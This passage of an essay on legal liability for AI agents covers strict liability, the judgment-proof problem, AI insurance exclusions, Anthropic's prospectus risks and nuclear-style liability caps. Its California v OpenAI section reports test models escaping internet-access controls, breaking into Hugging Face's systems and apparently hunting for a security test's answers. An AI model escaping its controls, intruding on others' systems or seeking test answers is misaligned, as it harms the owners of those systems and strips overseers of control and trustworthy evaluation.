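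Courts have long applied strict liability to people who keep tigers or use explosives. Unlike vicarious liability, it can apply even when the agent does nothing a good caretaker would have avoided. For example, if the agent restarts the boiler correctly after a power cut and the returning pressure bursts a hidden weak joint, a caretaker would not have been at fault, but a deployer could still be strictly liable.

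American law is less settled on whether an AI system is a product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a lawsuit that pleads both negligence and strict liability, though it concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. Claims against developers can also rest on agency law. In a case against Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, a court allowed a claim that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

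Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The law doesn't specify how to divide liability between the management company and the developer. They can divide the cost by contract, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes, in the analysis that PYMNTS summarises, that such a contract does not bind consumers or regulators.

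### The precaution nobody buys

All four rules depend on the liable party being able to pay. If they can't, the victim goes uncompensated, and the threat of liability loses much of its power to deter harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed both effects in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986).

Suppose a start-up with $10,000 in assets uses an AI agent to run the heating in large buildings. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flood that does $1 million of damage. Sensors costing $5,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%.

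The sensors cost $5,000 and reduce the expected damage from $20,000 to $10,000, so society would gain from them. But the start-up can't lose more than the $10,000 it has, so the sensors reduce its own expected loss only from $200 to $100. They would be worth buying for the start-up only if it had more than $500,000 to lose.

Shavell pointed out that such companies also take on too much risky work. If the heating service earns the start-up $12,000 a year before it pays for sensors or damage, the service should close, because it costs society $15,000 even with sensors. But the start-up keeps it running because its own expected loss is only $200.

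AI agents make this problem worse because a tiny company can now do work that used to need a large staff. A business managing 200 buildings once needed offices and vans, which a court could seize. A start-up can do the same work with a laptop and an AI subscription, which leaves a court little to seize.

Several arrangements change what the start-up, or someone else, stands to lose:

| Arrangement | Saving from the sensors | Does anyone buy them? |
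|---|---|---|
| The start-up has only its $10,000 | $100 | No |
| It also posts a $100,000 bond | $1,100 | No |
| It also posts a $1 million bond | $10,000 | Yes |
| It has full insurance, and the insurer checks for sensors | $10,000 off the premium | Yes |
| It has full insurance, but the insurer can't check | Nothing | No |
| A wealthy developer is liable | $10,000 | Yes, if the developer can install or insist on them |

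A bond is money that the start-up hands over in advance and loses if it causes damage. Nobody has to inspect the start-up for this to work, but few small companies have $1 million to set aside, so honest ones would have to close as well.

Compulsory insurance is cheaper for them, and most countries already require it of drivers. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $20,000 a year without sensors and $10,000 with them. Shavell later showed that this difference depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they cannot, they will charge everyone the same and the start-up will have no reason to buy sensors, although the insurance will still compensate flood victims.

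Holding the developer liable works best when the precaution is a change to the software, which can reach every building at once. But the developer can't easily see whether a customer has fitted a frost alarm or followed the manual. If it must pay regardless, it will probably require customers to do both by contract, or refuse to supply those it can't check.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can therefore help only if somebody will sell it. During 2026, some insurers have been pulling back from covering AI risks, while a few specialists have moved into the market.

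Many businesses have relied on ordinary liability policies that don't mention AI. A policy that covers burst pipes would normally pay whether a caretaker or a program had turned off the heating. This cover has become less certain. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Verisk wrote the exclusions for systems that produce content or responses, so a court might have to decide whether they apply to an agent that turns off a boiler. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

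Like the start-up, a company whose policy has such an exclusion can pay only from its own assets, and it may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

Specialist firms sell insurance specifically for AI. Since 2025, Armilla has worked with insurers at Lloyd's of London to offer a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. The audits let an insurer charge careful customers less. But if the agent is updated after an audit, the premium may no longer match the risk.

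The size of losses also limits what insurance can cover, especially if a flaw shared by every copy of an agent produces thousands of claims at once. Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Even a rich developer could not pay for a loss that large. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging for such risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If a company's agent causes $1 million of damage in a way that could easily have caused $100 billion, the court would add a sum for the risk the company ran. This makes the company pay while it still can. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and two juries' estimates could easily differ by a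 factor of a hundred.

### California v OpenAI

A developer's responsibility for its own agents is now before a court. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models undergoing security tests got past the controls on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on 16 November.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the break-in itself in a report of 26 August and said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a security test.

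The remaining claims are allegations on which the court has not yet made findings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states its facts "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has not yet proved them. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

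The state attributes the attack to the company, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", without asking whether an AI agent can commit a wrong. It calls the attack entirely foreseeable, given that the company decided to test dangerous models without proper oversight. This is the opposite of Oliver's loophole, because the company's lack of control is central to the case against it.

California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares). It wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, along with restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading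 statement, or every person who relied on one. Unlike Shavell's start-up, which can't pay for the harm it does, OpenAI has plenty of money. But a low penalty could weaken its incentives in much the same way, so the court orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose what could go wrong, so Anthropic's prospectus is a useful guide to what a developer considers unsettled. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page public filing of 26 October. Anthropic warns in the filing that AI systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention".

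Reuters, which had seen a version of Anthropic's prospectus in September, reported in *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) that customers and users could bring claims over agents that go rogue, under an uncertain legal framework. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic says it is unclear whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they bind the person or organisation that deployed the agent. Anthropic also says that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate".

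Lawyers write risk factors to protect the company from its own shareholders, so they tend to list every danger they can think of. Still, whether the agent counts as a product or a service determines which row of the table applies to the burst pipe in America. The limits on liability also matter to customers. If the Dublin company owes its tenant €20,000 and can recover no more than €500 from the developer under its contract, it bears nearly all of the loss even if the fault was in the agent.

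The same article reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that developers or users who instruct them would be liable. He also questioned whether an innocent user should pay for a result nobody foresaw. Under a strict liability rule for deployers, that user would have to pay.

### Would strict liability keep useful agents out?

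Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability will discourage companies from using agents unless they can manage and insure the risk. A small business can't easily estimate how often an agent will fail. If an insurer can't estimate this either, it will charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse coverage. The business may then keep doing the work by hand, even if the agent would have done it better.

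One reply is that under strict liability, a company pays only for harm that actually happens. If an agent saves the company €5,000 a year and causes €400 of damage, the company can pay for the damage and still keep most of the savings. An agent that does more damage than it saves shouldn't be running. Without liability, the tenants pay for the damage instead. The Dublin company can also spread the cost over all its rents, while the tenant bears the whole loss in one night.

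This reply is right about an agent considered alone, but companies choose between agents and people. Suppose human caretakers cause €1,000 of damage a year on average, and tenants can prove carelessness for only €300 of it. The agent causes €400 a year. If the agent is under strict liability and the caretaker is under negligence, the company pays €400 with the agent and €300 with the caretaker. Liability then favours the caretaker, who does more than twice as much damage. Abbott's case for neutral rules is strongest here. But neutrality alone doesn't justify putting both under negligence, because a rule that made the company pay for all heating failures, whoever ran the boiler, would be just as neutral. That rule would favour the agent by €600 a year.

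Since 1957 the United States has limited the liability of nuclear power companies for accidents. In return, they must buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion if an accident costs more. A similar scheme for the largest AI developers would limit the losses insurers have to price and give victims a fund they could rely on. But harm above the limit would fall on victims or taxpayers, and developers would have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Nuclear regulators partly make up for this weaker incentive by inspecting the plants.

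Strict liability is hardest to defend where most of the benefit goes to other people. A volunteer who runs an agent to find flaws in free software earns nothing from it, and one large claim could bankrupt them. Utah's patients might likewise lose a quick way to renew a prescription if a company that charges very little for the service were liable for every error. A legislature could exempt such uses, or it could pay for their insurance with public money, which would keep the agents running without leaving the people they harm to bear the cost.
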